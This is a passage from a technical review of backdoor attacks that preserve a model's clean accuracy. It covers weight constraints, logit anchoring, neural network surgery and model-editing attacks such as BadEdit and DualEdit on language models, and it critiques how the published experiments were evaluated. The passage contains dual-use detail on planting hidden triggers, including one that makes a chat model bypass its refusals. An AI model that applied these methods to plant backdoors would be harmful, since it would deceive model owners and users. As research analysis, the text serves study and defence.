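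They also tested how much the coefficients mattered. Clean accuracy reached its final level sooner with a larger α, and attack success did so with a larger β. Final performance was the same in both cases. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021), they varied α from 0.2 to 0.8, with β = 1 − α, and found that clean accuracy and attack success stayed close to their best values throughout.

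This appears to conflict with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's view that no fixed combination is optimal. Training time may explain the difference, since Doan and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes and the two-digit experiment ran for ten. If one model can do both tasks well, bad coefficients slow training but don't change the final result. Running the two-digit experiment for longer with fixed coefficients would test this explanation. If it is right, the 1.56-point gap should shrink.

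### Training without the clean loss

None of these comparisons includes a run with the clean-loss coefficient set to zero. Such a run would probably ruin main-task performance, but it would not distinguish the effect of a special objective from that of ordinary poisoning, which also trains on clean data.

The coefficient tests are more informative about the benefit of a special objective. In both the two-digit experiment and LIRA, the attacker could use all the clean training images. The hypothesis from the second section predicts that extra effort to preserve the main task then gains little. LIRA's results agree with this prediction to within rounding, but the two-digit results agree only if the gap came from the short training. Neither experiment tested an attacker with few clean examples, who should benefit most.

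## How can a finished classifier be changed without disturbing it?

An attacker who starts from a finished classifier can try to preserve its behavior by restricting changes to its weights or by penalizing changes in its outputs. In the most direct comparison, where the attacker had very little clean data, penalizing output changes avoided 16% to 83% of the accuracy loss caused by ordinary poisoning. Penalizing weight changes helped less and sometimes made that loss worse.

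### The attacker's position

Garg and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor, and posts the altered copy on a fake website or puts it in place of the original on a hacked server. This attacker has the original weights but may lack the training data, which are often private or very large.

In their ICLR 2022 paper on logit anchoring, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker with only 640 images or 64 sentences. Garg and colleagues assumed that the attacker still had all the training data, so their results show the effect of limiting the weights when data are plentiful.

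### Limiting the change in each weight

Garg and colleagues call a small, deliberate change to a trained model's weights an **adversarial weight perturbation**. In their attack, the attacker keeps every weight within a distance ε of its original value by moving it back to that limit whenever a training step takes it too far. The attacker trains the model to predict the attacker's label on triggered inputs and to match the original model's predictions, rather than the correct labels, on clean inputs.

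They tested three sizes of network on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy, with the attack success rate in parentheses.

| Network | Original | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.005 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.48% | 86.82% (18%) | 87.27% (91%) | 90.21% (100%) |
| ResNet-32 | 92.34% | 88.25% (37%) | 90.43% (99%) | 91.82% (100%) |
| ResNet-56 | 93.27% | 89.34% (75%) | 91.95% (100%) | 92.89% (100%) |

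A tighter limit lowered both clean accuracy and attack success. In the two-weight example from the second section, a limit of 0.5 would rule out the least damaging change and force the attacker to lower both weights by 0.5, which raises the clean loss about 25 times as much. The limit is therefore a poor way to preserve the main task. It mainly helps the attacker evade detection, since small changes can pass for rounding errors.

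Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when data was scarce. With 640 CIFAR-10 images, two versions of this limit gave clean accuracies of 92.79% and 92.95%, compared with 93.58% for ordinary poisoning.

Without a limit, accuracy fell by 1.27 points for the smallest network, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.38 for the largest, which is consistent with larger networks having more spare capacity. These drops also show that an attacker with all the training data and a term for matching the original predictions can still lose some accuracy. Garg and colleagues did not run ordinary poisoning for comparison, so we can't tell whether the matching term helped.

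Garg and colleagues found that some text classifiers became more accurate after the attack. One that separates subjective from objective sentences rose from 88.01% to 89.96% when there was no limit on how much the weights could change. They suggest that the extra training examples may have helped. If so, the gain from further training can hide a loss of almost two points caused by the attack.

### Penalizing changes in the weights

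The L2 penalty described in the second section, which penalizes squared weight changes, sets no fixed limit on how much any weight can change. But it treats all weights alike, so it has the same main weakness as a fixed limit.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) avoids this by multiplying each weight's squared change by the weight's estimated importance. The estimate, called the Fisher information, approximates how sharply the clean loss curves when that weight alone changes. Half the sum of these products approximates the rise in clean loss that the attacker wants to avoid. The approximation ignores interactions between weights, and an attacker with 640 images has to estimate millions of importances from them.

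Zhang and colleagues tested a modified version of EWC in which they rescaled the importances to sum to one across the whole network, multiplied them by 0.9 and added 0.1 to each. BERT, the language model in their text experiments, has 110 million weights, so the average rescaled importance is less than one hundred-millionth, and the added 0.1 is far larger for nearly every weight. If they ran the formula as printed, their EWC was close to a plain L2 penalty, and its results provide little evidence about whether weighting by curvature preserves accuracy.

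### Changing only a few weights

An attacker can also leave almost all the weights unchanged. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) compared several ways to do this in *Neural Network Surgery*.

One way to change only a few weights is to penalize the absolute size of the changes, which is known as an L1 penalty. Its pull stays constant as a weight nears its original value, so it can cancel small changes completely, whereas the pull of an L2 penalty weakens and leaves many tiny changes. The most successful method instead first trained all the weights, then repeatedly restored those that had changed least to their original values until only a chosen number differed.

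They used the whole CIFAR-10 training set and a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights:

| Weights changed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.87% | – |
| All (ordinary poisoning) | 92.72% | 98.56% |
| 500 | 94.01% | 98.25% |
| 100 | 93.65% | 97.97% |
| 10 | 92.76% | 96.87% |
| 3 | 91.47% | 95.51% |
| 1 | 92.88% | 10.50% |

Changing 500 weights avoided all the accuracy loss from ordinary poisoning, and the attack succeeded nearly as often. When the attacker could change only very few weights, the backdoor was weaker and accuracy also fell, because the attacker had to change those weights even if the main task depended on them.

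The location of the changes helps explain the result. In a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the trigger was a rare word, and more than half of the 1,000 weights the attack changed belonged to the list of numbers that represents that word. Ordinary reviews almost never contain the word, so changing its representation has little effect on how they are classified. In the image classifier, the three-weight attack always changed weights that fed the same channel of one layer, and that channel usually responded strongly to the trigger.

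Zhang, Ren and colleagues also proved a result about the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. They used the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a family of classifiers can assign labels in every possible combination. If the attacker may change any m of a perceptron's d weights, the VC dimension of the possible results is between m and

2(m + 1) log₂(ed / (m + 1)),

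where e is about 2.718 and m must be less than roughly 0.37d. With 1,000 weights, of which the attacker may change ten, the upper limit is about 175, compared with 1,000 when all the weights are free. Fewer free weights therefore allow less variety in the classifier's behavior. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining changes leave the main task alone, as the three-weight attack shows.

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) considers an attacker who has some examples for the backdoor but no clean data, and who may edit only the last layer of a finished face-recognition network. The attacker calculates the edit directly instead of training, aiming to cause errors on only a few chosen people. Without clean data to train on, the attacker has to design the edit itself to preserve the network's performance on everyone else.

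### Anchoring the outputs

**Logit anchoring** penalizes changes in the model's scores on clean inputs. A classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Let sᵢ be the original model's score for class i and sᵢ\* the backdoored model's score. The anchoring loss for one input is

anchoring loss = Σᵢ (sᵢ\* − sᵢ)².

The attacker averages this over the clean examples and minimizes

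(mixed loss + λ × anchoring loss) / (1 + λ),

where the mixed loss is the ordinary poisoning objective. A larger λ holds the scores more firmly in place.

Keeping the scores close also keeps the probabilities close. For class i, let εᵢ = sᵢ\* − sᵢ be the change in score and pᵢ the original probability. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the εᵢ matter. If ε̄ = Σᵢ pᵢεᵢ is their weighted average, small changes in the scores move each probability by about pᵢ(εᵢ − ε̄).

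Zhang and colleagues measure the overall change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/pᵢ\*), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For small changes,

KL divergence ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(εᵢ − ε̄)² ≤ ½ Σᵢ pᵢεᵢ² ≤ ½ Σᵢ εᵢ².

The first inequality holds because a variance cannot exceed the average square, and the second because no probability exceeds one. The divergence is therefore at most about half the anchoring loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities is then at most about the square root of the anchoring loss.

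Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the backdoor raises the first class's score by 0.2 and lowers the second's by 0.2. The probabilities move to about 93% and 7%. The anchoring loss is 0.08, so the KL divergence should be at most about 0.04, and it is actually about 0.0065.

The bound applies only to the inputs on which the attacker measured the scores. For other inputs, the attacker relies on the model responding similarly.

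### How much accuracy anchoring saves

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary poisoning with anchoring, using a ResNet-34 on three image datasets and BERT on two sets of film reviews. The attacker had 640 images or 64 sentences. "Cost avoided" is the share of the accuracy loss from ordinary poisoning that anchoring avoided.

| Dataset | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | Anchoring | Cost avoided |
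|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.72% | 93.58% | 94.41% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.79% | 75.90% | 78.30% | 83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.27% | 53.39% | 55.42% | 16% |
| IMDB reviews | 93.59% | 78.91% | 84.85% | 40% |
| SST-2 reviews | 92.32% | 87.61% | 88.53% | 20% |

The shares for text are uncertain because results varied a lot with the choice of the 64 sentences. An early version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives averages over five runs, in which anchoring raised accuracy from 79.70% to 89.38% on IMDB and from 83.30% to 87.20% on SST-2. By these averages, anchoring avoided about 70% of the accuracy loss on IMDB and 43% on SST-2. For CIFAR-10 the averages give 71%, close to the figure in the table.

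As with the CIFAR-10 result in the second section, the backdoor may not be the only cause of the loss. Further training on a small sample may account for much of the 12.88-point loss on Tiny-ImageNet and the 14.68-point loss on IMDB. On images, the attacker's training went through that sample at least 200 times. Anchoring would still help the attacker, but partly by preventing damage that any tuning on so little data would cause.

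The next table compares anchoring with the penalties on weights. It shows the difference in clean accuracy from ordinary poisoning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | L2 penalty | EWC | L1 penalty | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.10 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.13 | −0.72 | +0.17 | +2.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −0.06 | −0.37 | −0.95 | +2.03 |
| IMDB | +1.34 | +4.07 | +4.73 | +5.94 |
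| SST-2 | +0.69 | −0.34 | +0.46 | +0.92 |

Anchoring preserved the most accuracy on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues represented surgery with the L1 penalty, one of the weaker methods in the surgery experiments. They did not test the method that restores the least-changed weights, so anchoring's advantage over the best form of surgery is unknown.

In another experiment, the attacker matched the scores of a different ResNet-34, trained separately on the full data, instead of the original model's scores. Clean accuracy was 94.52%, slightly higher than with anchoring. Matching the scores of a smaller network, itself only 93.87% accurate, still raised clean accuracy to 94.32%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on staying close to the original model. The scores of any well-trained model seem to supply information about the main task that 640 labeled images lack.

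### Attack success and the choice of penalty

Anchoring also lowered the attack success rate on all five datasets. The largest drop was 2.20 points on CIFAR-100, from 96.30% to 94.10%, nearly as large as the 2.40-point gain in clean accuracy. The rate fell from 90.05% to 88.39% on Tiny-ImageNet and by less than 0.4 points on the other three datasets.

Part of anchoring's advantage may therefore come from its weaker backdoor. Zhang and colleagues fixed the share of poisoned examples at 50% and did not test whether ordinary poisoning with a smaller share would reach the same balance between accuracy and attack success. On CIFAR-10, stopping ordinary poisoning early raised accuracy by only 0.10 points and lowered attack success by 0.18 points, so shorter training alone does not match anchoring there.

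The way they chose λ also favors anchoring. They tried 22 values on images and 19 on text, and kept the one with the highest sum of clean accuracy and attack success. They describe no separate data for making this choice. They used the same sum to decide which stage of each training run to report. Ordinary poisoning has no λ, so it had fewer chances to produce a good result by luck.

By that sum, anchoring beat ordinary poisoning by 0.48 points on CIFAR-10, 0.20 on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 on Tiny-ImageNet. Picking the best of 22 attempts could produce margins this small, but the 5.86-point margin on IMDB is much harder to explain that way. The five repeated runs also make it unlikely that the gains in clean accuracy are due to chance, but the paper does not report attack success rates for those runs.

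### With the full training data

When the attacker had all of CIFAR-10 and started from the trained model, anchoring reached 94.93% accuracy, compared with 94.79% for ordinary poisoning. Both figures are slightly above the original model's accuracy, and both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Anchoring's advantage shrank from 0.83 points to 0.14, or about 14 of the 10,000 test images. The weight penalties, which had helped slightly with 640 images, now left accuracy 0.40 to 0.57 points lower than ordinary poisoning did.

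This is the pattern that the scarce-data hypothesis predicts, but Zhang and colleagues report full-data figures for only one dataset.

The surgery experiments are evidence against the hypothesis. The attacker had the full training set in these experiments too, yet ordinary poisoning lost 1.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.89 on SST-2, and surgery avoided both losses. On IMDB, ordinary poisoning lost 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant.

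The training settings may explain the difference on CIFAR-10. The surgery experiments used a learning rate ten times as high and batches a quarter of the size, so training was noisier and could have moved the model further from a good solution. The network also uses running averages of its internal signals to rescale those signals. Zhang, Ren and colleagues froze these averages during surgery but apparently not during ordinary poisoning, where the triggered images could have shifted them.

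The accuracy loss on SST-2 is about 16 of only 873 test sentences. The original model was the best of ten saved versions, chosen by accuracy on those same sentences, so its score was probably slightly inflated by chance. A method that changes 1,000 of 110 million weights largely keeps this chance gain, while ordinary poisoning can lose it.

The hypothesis has not been refuted, but it is too narrow. Explicitly preserving main-task performance can apparently also help an attacker who has plenty of data, if the training settings keep ordinary poisoning from reaching a good compromise. The two-digit experiment in the previous section, in which training was short, also suggested this.

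### Equal accuracy with different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree. If one misclassifies only images 1 to 5 in a set of 100 and the other misclassifies only images 6 to 10, both are 95% accurate, but they give different answers on ten images. Zhang and colleagues call agreement on individual inputs **instance-wise consistency**. It matters to anyone who has the original model and can compare its answers with the altered copy's.

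One measure is the logit distance, which is the squared changes in the scores, summed over the classes and then averaged. With 640 CIFAR-10 images, anchoring reduced it from 1.387 to 0.356. A large reduction is expected, because anchoring minimizes this distance.

The correlation between the two models' correct answers is a more independent test. It equals one when both models classify exactly the same images correctly. Anchoring raised it from 0.697 to 0.859. Combined with the accuracy figures, and assuming that the correlations refer to the 10,000 test images, these values imply the following numbers of changed results:

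| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Newly wrong | Newly right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning, 640 images | 226 | 112 | −114 |
| Anchoring, 640 images | 88 | 57 | −31 |
| Ordinary poisoning, full data | 126 | 133 | +7 |
| Anchoring, full data | 77 | 98 | +21 |

With the full data, ordinary poisoning changed the number of correctly classified images by only seven, but about 259 images went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An attack can therefore disturb the main task while barely changing accuracy. Anchoring reduced these changes to about 175 images but made little difference to accuracy.

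Surgery also improved consistency. On CIFAR-10, changing 500 weights raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.819, and on SST-2, changing 1,000 weights raised it from 0.511 to 0.920.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because further training without a trigger would also change some answers. Neither paper reports how many, but the number could be large. When Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoored model from random weights, its accuracy was almost the same as the original's, but the correlation was only 0.547, which implies about 450 changed results.

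## How does model editing put backdoors into language models, and what does it preserve?

Model editing changes some of a language model's weights with a formula instead of training. The formula includes a term that uses ordinary text to help preserve the model's other behavior. Attackers have used editing to insert backdoors that barely lower scores on common tests. In one comparison, the edited model lost 0.2 points on a question-answering test, while a model backdoored by ordinary poisoning lost 11.1. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the text used to preserve each model's behavior, not from editing itself. Tests of other edited models have found losses of 7 and 19 points on single tasks.

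### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time in two steps. The first step turns the token and its context into a list of numbers, the key k. The second multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce the value, Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second step as a memory. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark, and the value contains what the model has learned about it, including that it is in Seattle.

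To find where the model stores such facts, Meng and colleagues garbled the subject's name so that the model failed to answer. They then restored the original internal signals one place at a time and checked which ones brought back the right answer. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the signals that mattered most came from the middle layers' feed-forward networks at the last token of the name.

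Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. It averages the key for "Space Needle" over several contexts to get k\*, and searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then calculates a change to W that makes k\* retrieve v\*.

### The covariance matrix as preservation term

Many changes to W would achieve this. Take a single number in the layer's output, and let d be the list of changes to the weights that produce it. For any key k, this output changes by dᵀk. Squaring the change and adding it up over the keys from a sample of ordinary text gives

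disturbance = Σ(dᵀk)² = dᵀCd, where C = Σkkᵀ.

C is an uncentered covariance matrix of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. It describes how large each entry of the key tends to be on ordinary text, and which entries tend to be large together.

If the new fact requires this output to change by r, ROME chooses the d that satisfies dᵀk\* = r with the least disturbance:

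d = r · C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), which causes a disturbance of r² / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

This is the formula from the second section for the change that least harms the main task, with the covariance matrix C in place of the curvature matrix H and k\* in place of the gradient g. C is therefore the preservation term.

The two-weight example from the second section also applies to a key with two entries. With C = diag(100, 1) and k\* = (1, 1), the shortest change, which ignores C, causes about 25 times as much disturbance as ROME's.

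Like logit anchoring, this term penalizes squared changes in outputs on clean inputs and needs no labels. But logit anchoring compares the model's final scores on whatever examples the attacker has, while this term measures changes in one layer's output, using a covariance matrix that summarizes a large body of text and that the attacker can reuse without the text. The term weights all changes in that layer's output equally, although later layers may amplify some and discard others.

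ROME has a second, smaller preservation term. While searching for v\*, it penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that editing the landmark's location doesn't also change the model's description of what it is.

### Many associations at once

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of associations together. Let K₀ contain the old keys as columns and M₀ their values, and let K₁ and M₁ contain the new ones. The method assumes that pretraining left the weights W₀ at the least-squares optimum for the old pairs, so W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. The best weights W₀ + Δ for old and new pairs together satisfy

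(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the old values, which nobody knows, and leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the gap between the new values and what the old weights produce, and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over sampled text. They give 15,000 as a typical λ, which makes ordinary text count like 15,000 average keys.

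A larger λ protects old associations more and weakens new ones. With a single new key k, the edit makes a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended change, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the two-entry example, s is 1.01, so the edit makes about half the change and causes about a quarter of the disturbance. Multiplying λ by ten reduces the fraction to 9%.

ROME instead requires the new association to hold exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods otherwise share one objective, which combines preservation and memorization. It also finds that they damage models to a similar extent.

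### From facts to triggers

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted MEMIT to backdoors. A fact has a fairly stable key because a name like "Space Needle" means much the same in every sentence, but a trigger's key varies with the text around it, and the trigger has to work in any film review or news article.

The ROME formula shows why one key is then too few. After an edit for the key k\*, the output for another key k changes by

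r × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

If the trigger's key in a new sentence gives a ratio of 0.3, the edit makes only 30% of the intended change there. The same ratio, computed for a clean key, gives the size of the edit's side effect on that key, so an edit can both fail on triggered inputs and alter clean ones.

Li and colleagues therefore used 15 example texts, each with and without the trigger, and derived a separate key and value from each. The change to the weight matrix W in one layer is

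Δ = R_b K_bᵀ (C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ (C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹.

The symbols have these meanings:

- **K_b** contains the backdoor keys, one column for each triggered text.
- **R_b** is the gap between the values that would produce the attacker's answer and the values that W currently gives for those keys. Li and colleagues divide it among several layers, so each layer makes part of the change.
- **K_c** and **R_c** are the corresponding keys and gap for the clean texts, where the target is the correct answer.
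- **C** is the covariance matrix of ordinary keys, computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Each half of the edit uses the MEMIT formula. The first adds the backdoor, and the second is meant to repair any damage the first does to the model's performance on clean examples of the same task. The second half pushes the model toward correct labels rather than its original outputs, much as the clean examples do in ordinary poisoning, and can improve the model slightly. On one news-sorting test, accuracy rose from 61.48% to 62.53%.

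The exact solution for all the pairs together would include both sets of keys in a single inverse, so the sum also differs from that solution. Li and colleagues varied the layers, the triggers and the number of examples, but didn't test the attack without C or without the clean half, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

### The results

The main comparison used SST-2, the film-review task from the previous section, with a few labeled examples in each prompt. To measure side effects, Li and colleagues also tested the models on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, and counted answers that exactly matched the reference. The table shows results for GPT-2-XL when every attacker had 15 examples.

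| GPT-2-XL | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 attack success | CoQA exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.12% | – | 44.50% |
| Ordinary poisoning (fine-tuning) | 52.64% | 75.23% | 33.40% |
| Logit anchoring | 82.50% | 78.06% | 34.63% |
| BadEdit | 86.08% | 100% | 44.30% |

BadEdit lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.66% to 92.55% and the CoQA score from 55.60% to 55.50%. Ordinary poisoning lowered them to 49.08% and 37.50%, and logit anchoring lowered them to 73.05% and 36.73%. BadEdit's drop on SST-2 is smaller than one misclassified test sentence would cause, so the figures are presumably averages over several prompts. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, gave similar results.

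Logit anchoring preserved little beyond what it measured. On GPT-2-XL, it avoided 89% of the performance loss that ordinary poisoning caused on SST-2, but only 11% of the loss on CoQA. On GPT-J, it avoided 55% of the loss on SST-2 and did slightly worse than ordinary poisoning on CoQA.

### What the comparison measures

Fifteen examples are very few for training 1.5 billion weights, and Li and colleagues suspect that the competing methods overfitted. These methods had an accuracy near 50% on a task with two answers, which is no better than guessing. A fairer comparison would give them more data.

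When Li and colleagues used SST-2's full training set of 67,349 sentences, attack success rose above 99%, but GPT-2-XL's exact match on CoQA was 31.60% after ordinary poisoning and 33.40% after logit anchoring, slightly lower than with 15 examples. After ordinary poisoning, the model lost a similar share of its original CoQA score with 15, 150, 1,500 and 67,349 examples (25%, 27%, 26% and 29%).

More film reviews could hardly have helped the other two methods, because neither had a term that covered question answering. Both preserved performance on film reviews, while BadEdit's covariance matrix came from encyclopedia articles on many subjects. CoQA's passages are probably much closer to those articles than to one-sentence reviews. The comparison therefore changes both how the attacker modifies the weights and the range of text on which the attacker tries to preserve performance.

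BadEdit also changed far fewer weights, modifying about 31 million in GPT-2-XL, while ordinary poisoning and logit anchoring trained all 1.5 billion. Another attack in the comparison trained only the first few layers on poisoned data. With the full data, it scored 37.90% on CoQA, avoiding about half the loss from ordinary poisoning. On GPT-J it avoided only 8% of the loss, so training fewer weights doesn't reliably explain BadEdit's advantage.

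Two experiments would separate these effects. One would use the same general text that BadEdit used in logit anchoring or ordinary poisoning. The other would compute BadEdit's covariance matrix from film reviews alone. By the calculation in the second section, ordinary poisoning should lose little performance if the training mixture contains enough general text. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on clean film reviews, which might lose much of its CoQA score even without a backdoor.

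The hypothesis about scarce clean data therefore needs rewording for language models. The number of clean examples matters less than whether they represent the main task, which for a general-purpose model includes almost anything a user might ask. Even 67,349 film reviews give an attacker too little data that represents this task.

### When the data cover the tested task

In a more recent experiment, the poisoned training data did cover the task the models were tested on. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked AI models to insert backdoors into other networks by directly editing their weights. The editing model received the weights and a written description of the desired behavior, but no examples of the task. It could not run the target network or compute gradients.

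OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three target networks. The table compares its edits with poisoned fine-tuning starting from the same clean model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Clean starting model | Accuracy cost of poisoning (attack success) | Accuracy cost of editing (attack success) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorting news, full fine-tuning | 0.77 points (100%) | 0.29 points (100%) |
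| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorting news, LoRA | 0.49 points (100%) | 0.19 points (100%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 points (94.58%) | 1.43 points (100%) |
| Small network, handwritten digits | −0.20 points (99.82%) | 0.00 points (100%) |

At equal attack success, editing the language model preserved 0.48 and 0.30 points more accuracy than poisoning it, or about 36 and 23 of the 7,600 test articles. These gains are small compared with the 11 points BadEdit preserved on CoQA, as expected if most of BadEdit's advantage came from covering more kinds of text. This evidence is indirect because the two comparisons used different target models and editing methods. Poisoning also involved further training, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat by itself.

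Each figure in the table describes one edited model. Wang and colleagues did not have complete records of every editing attempt, so the results show that such edits are possible, but not how often they work. Results also varied widely between editors, and changing fewer weights did not guarantee less damage, as with the three-weight attack in the previous section. On ResNet-18, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights of any successful editor, 29,769, but clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 69.47%. Astra changed 83,407 weights and kept clean accuracy at 90.53%.

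### Other ways to preserve clean behavior

*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used the MEMIT formula to insert a backdoor that adds harmful content to otherwise normal answers. Clean performance barely changed on Llama-2-7b-chat. For example, its news summaries scored 28.01 before editing and 27.48 after editing with 30 examples, measured by word overlap with a reference summary.

On Baichuan2-7b-chat, however, accuracy fell by 19 points on film reviews, from 89.90% to 70.75%, but by only 0.5 points on a fact-recall task. The covariance term evidently doesn't guarantee that the edit will preserve accuracy on a given task. After Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the edited model on clean reviews, its accuracy matched that of an unedited model with the same training (96.55%), and the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The clean training restored accuracy on the main task without removing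 the backdoor, much as honest participants' training does in federated learning.

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the covariance penalty with a strict constraint, ΔK₀ = 0, which keeps the edited layer's output unchanged for every sampled clean key. The penalty would enforce the same constraint if its weight were infinite. An exact solution may not exist, because a large sample of keys can span every direction in the key space. The method therefore treats the least-used directions as unused, so it preserves the outputs only approximately. It also takes clean keys only from the last token of each prompt, so the constraint doesn't directly cover other positions.

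Attackers can also preserve a model's behavior by choosing which neurons to edit. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which rewrites neurons that are nearly inactive on a set of harmless prompts. According to the paper, a neuron is dormant only relative to the text used to measure it. A neuron that is inactive in everyday conversation might matter for text about chemistry or in Hungarian. The other methods have the same limit because a covariance matrix or a set of clean keys also describes only the text it came from.

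*Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original weights unchanged. It attacks image models and models that combine images and text, such as CLIP. The attack inserts a lookup table that detects the trigger and replaces the model's internal representation of the picture with that of a picture from the attacker's target class. If nothing in the table matches, the model runs as before. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, one version of the attack did not reduce accuracy and another reduced it by up to 1.99 points, presumably because some clean pictures matched the table by mistake. This is close to the ideal mentioned in the first section, a separate network that detects the trigger, but it works only if the user accepts an altered architecture.

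### Damage that short tests can miss

In most tests of these attacks, the model only has to produce a label, a name or a short reply. For example, when Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on conversation, the edited GPT-2-XL's replies to ordinary prompts stayed 98% similar to the original model's, but those replies were limited to 30 tokens. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls it an open question whether BadEdit works for more complex generation.

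Long outputs could reveal damage that short ones don't, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit changes the model's choice of token once in every thousand tokens, independently. A 30-token reply would then remain identical 97% of the time, but a 2,000-token chain of reasoning only 14% of the time. A high similarity score on short replies is therefore weak evidence that long ones will stay the same, though a different token need not lead to a wrong answer.

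Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of abilities in *DualEdit*. They used the ROME formula to insert a backdoor that makes a chat model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They ran seven benchmarks on clean inputs before and after the edit. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Largest drop on one benchmark |
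|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.56% → 61.01% | 20.39% → 22.44% | 0.37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.64% → 79.72% | 74.37% → 73.01% | 6.00 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.50% → 81.54% | 84.76% → 80.09% | 7.14 points |

Jiang and colleagues call this degradation minimal and report an average drop of just under 1.48 points. That average includes the gain on Llama-2-7B, the oldest and weakest of the three models. The two newer models lost 1.92 and 2.96 points. They had more ability to lose, especially in mathematics, where Llama-2-7B solved only a fifth of the problems before the edit. Tests on old models may therefore understate how much an edit degrades a capable one.

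The length of the answers doesn't fully explain these losses, since Qwen2.5-7B's largest drop was on multiple-choice science questions and Llama-3.1-8B's was on judging whether a sentence answers a question. Both drops are far larger than those BadEdit reported on CoQA. The experiment didn't include ordinary poisoning, so it doesn't show whether editing preserves more ability than poisoning would.

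Repeated edits do more damage. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J 10,000 new facts and then tested it on unrelated ones. Its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 26.6% after MEMIT inserted all the facts together, and to 0.9% after ROME inserted them one by one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also does damage when it inserts facts one at a time. As the edits accumulated, the model got steadily worse at recalling facts about similar subjects. It also forgot some of the earlier edits, about a third as many as with ROME.

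The preservation term only partly protects against this. ROME's covariance matrix describes keys from the original model, so it gives no special protection to facts that earlier edits added. Each edit also changes the signals that reach later layers, so a matrix computed beforehand is less accurate there. BadEdit inserts its 15 examples in five successive batches, far fewer edits than in these experiments, so a sudden collapse is unlikely. Gradual damage matters more for an attacker who adds many backdoors, or for an owner who keeps editing a model without knowing that someone else has already edited it.

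## How should a claim of no accuracy loss be tested?

Researchers usually support a claim of no accuracy loss by testing one backdoored model and one reference model on the same inputs. If they report only the two accuracies, a loss of half a percentage point is hard to distinguish from chance, and many losses in earlier sections are smaller. Benchmarks that run many attacks under the same conditions do not show that attackers who control training preserve more accuracy than attackers who only poison the data.

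### A fair reference model

The reference model should get the same training as the backdoored model, except for the backdoor. If the attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model, the reference model should get the same amount of fine-tuning, which it did not get in the malicious-code experiments on ImageNet.

The measured accuracy loss also depends on the reference model's training data. If an attacker relabels 5% of the training images, the backdoored model has 5% fewer correct examples to learn from. Comparing it with a reference trained on the full clean set gives the owner's total loss, while comparing it with one trained only on the untouched 95% gives the part due to the backdoor itself.

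### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the inputs a model might meet, so measured accuracy varies with the sample. For a model with accuracy p on n test inputs, the standard error is

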